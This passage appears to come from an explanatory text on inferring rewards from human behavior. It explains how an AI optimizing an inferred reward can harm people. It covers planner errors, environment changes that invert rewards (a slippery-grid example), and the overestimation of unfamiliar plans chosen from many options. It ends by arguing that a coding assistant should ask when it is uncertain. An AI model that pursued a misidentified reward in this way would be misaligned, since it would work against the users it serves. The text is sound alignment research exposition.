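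Errors in the inferred reward may matter much more when an AI optimizes it than when an economist uses it to forecast. A forecast combines the inferred reward with the assumed planner, so an error in one can cancel an error in the other. An AI keeps the reward but replaces the assumed planner with its own, much better one. If it has mistaken the commuter's false belief about her walk for a love of being at home, it will help her stay at home, and she will miss the train.

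An AI may also change the environment. According to Skalse and Abate, a reward inferred using any of the three standard planners is not guaranteed to work with new transition probabilities or a new discount factor, even if the assumed planner is correct. Only a change of starting point is always safe. In their example, someone walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to land her directly to the right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the right. One reward gives her 1 for each outcome, and another gives her $-1$ for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1, so her behavior on the slippery floor can't distinguish them. If an AI dries the floor, a step to the right will always land directly to the right, where the first reward is 1 and the second is $-1$.

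The problem gets worse as an AI considers more options. An economist might compare three subsidies, while an AI might search through thousands of plans, and the plan that scores highest is likely to be one whose reward is overestimated. Suppose all the options are equally good, and the inferred reward for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest-scoring of three options will be overestimated by 0.85, and the highest-scoring of a thousand by 3.2. Unfamiliar plans are especially likely to be overestimated enough to score highest, because there is little data about them and the errors are therefore larger.

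Designers can limit the damage by giving the AI the whole identified set instead of a single reward. The coding assistant knows only that $c$ is above 4. If a change has a 10 percent chance of breaking something, going ahead is worth $0.9 - 0.1c$ more to the user than asking. She therefore loses less than 0.5 if the assistant asks unnecessarily, but she could lose any amount if it goes ahead, because her choice puts no upper limit on $c$. Although the assistant can't tell which option is better for her, it has good reason to ask.
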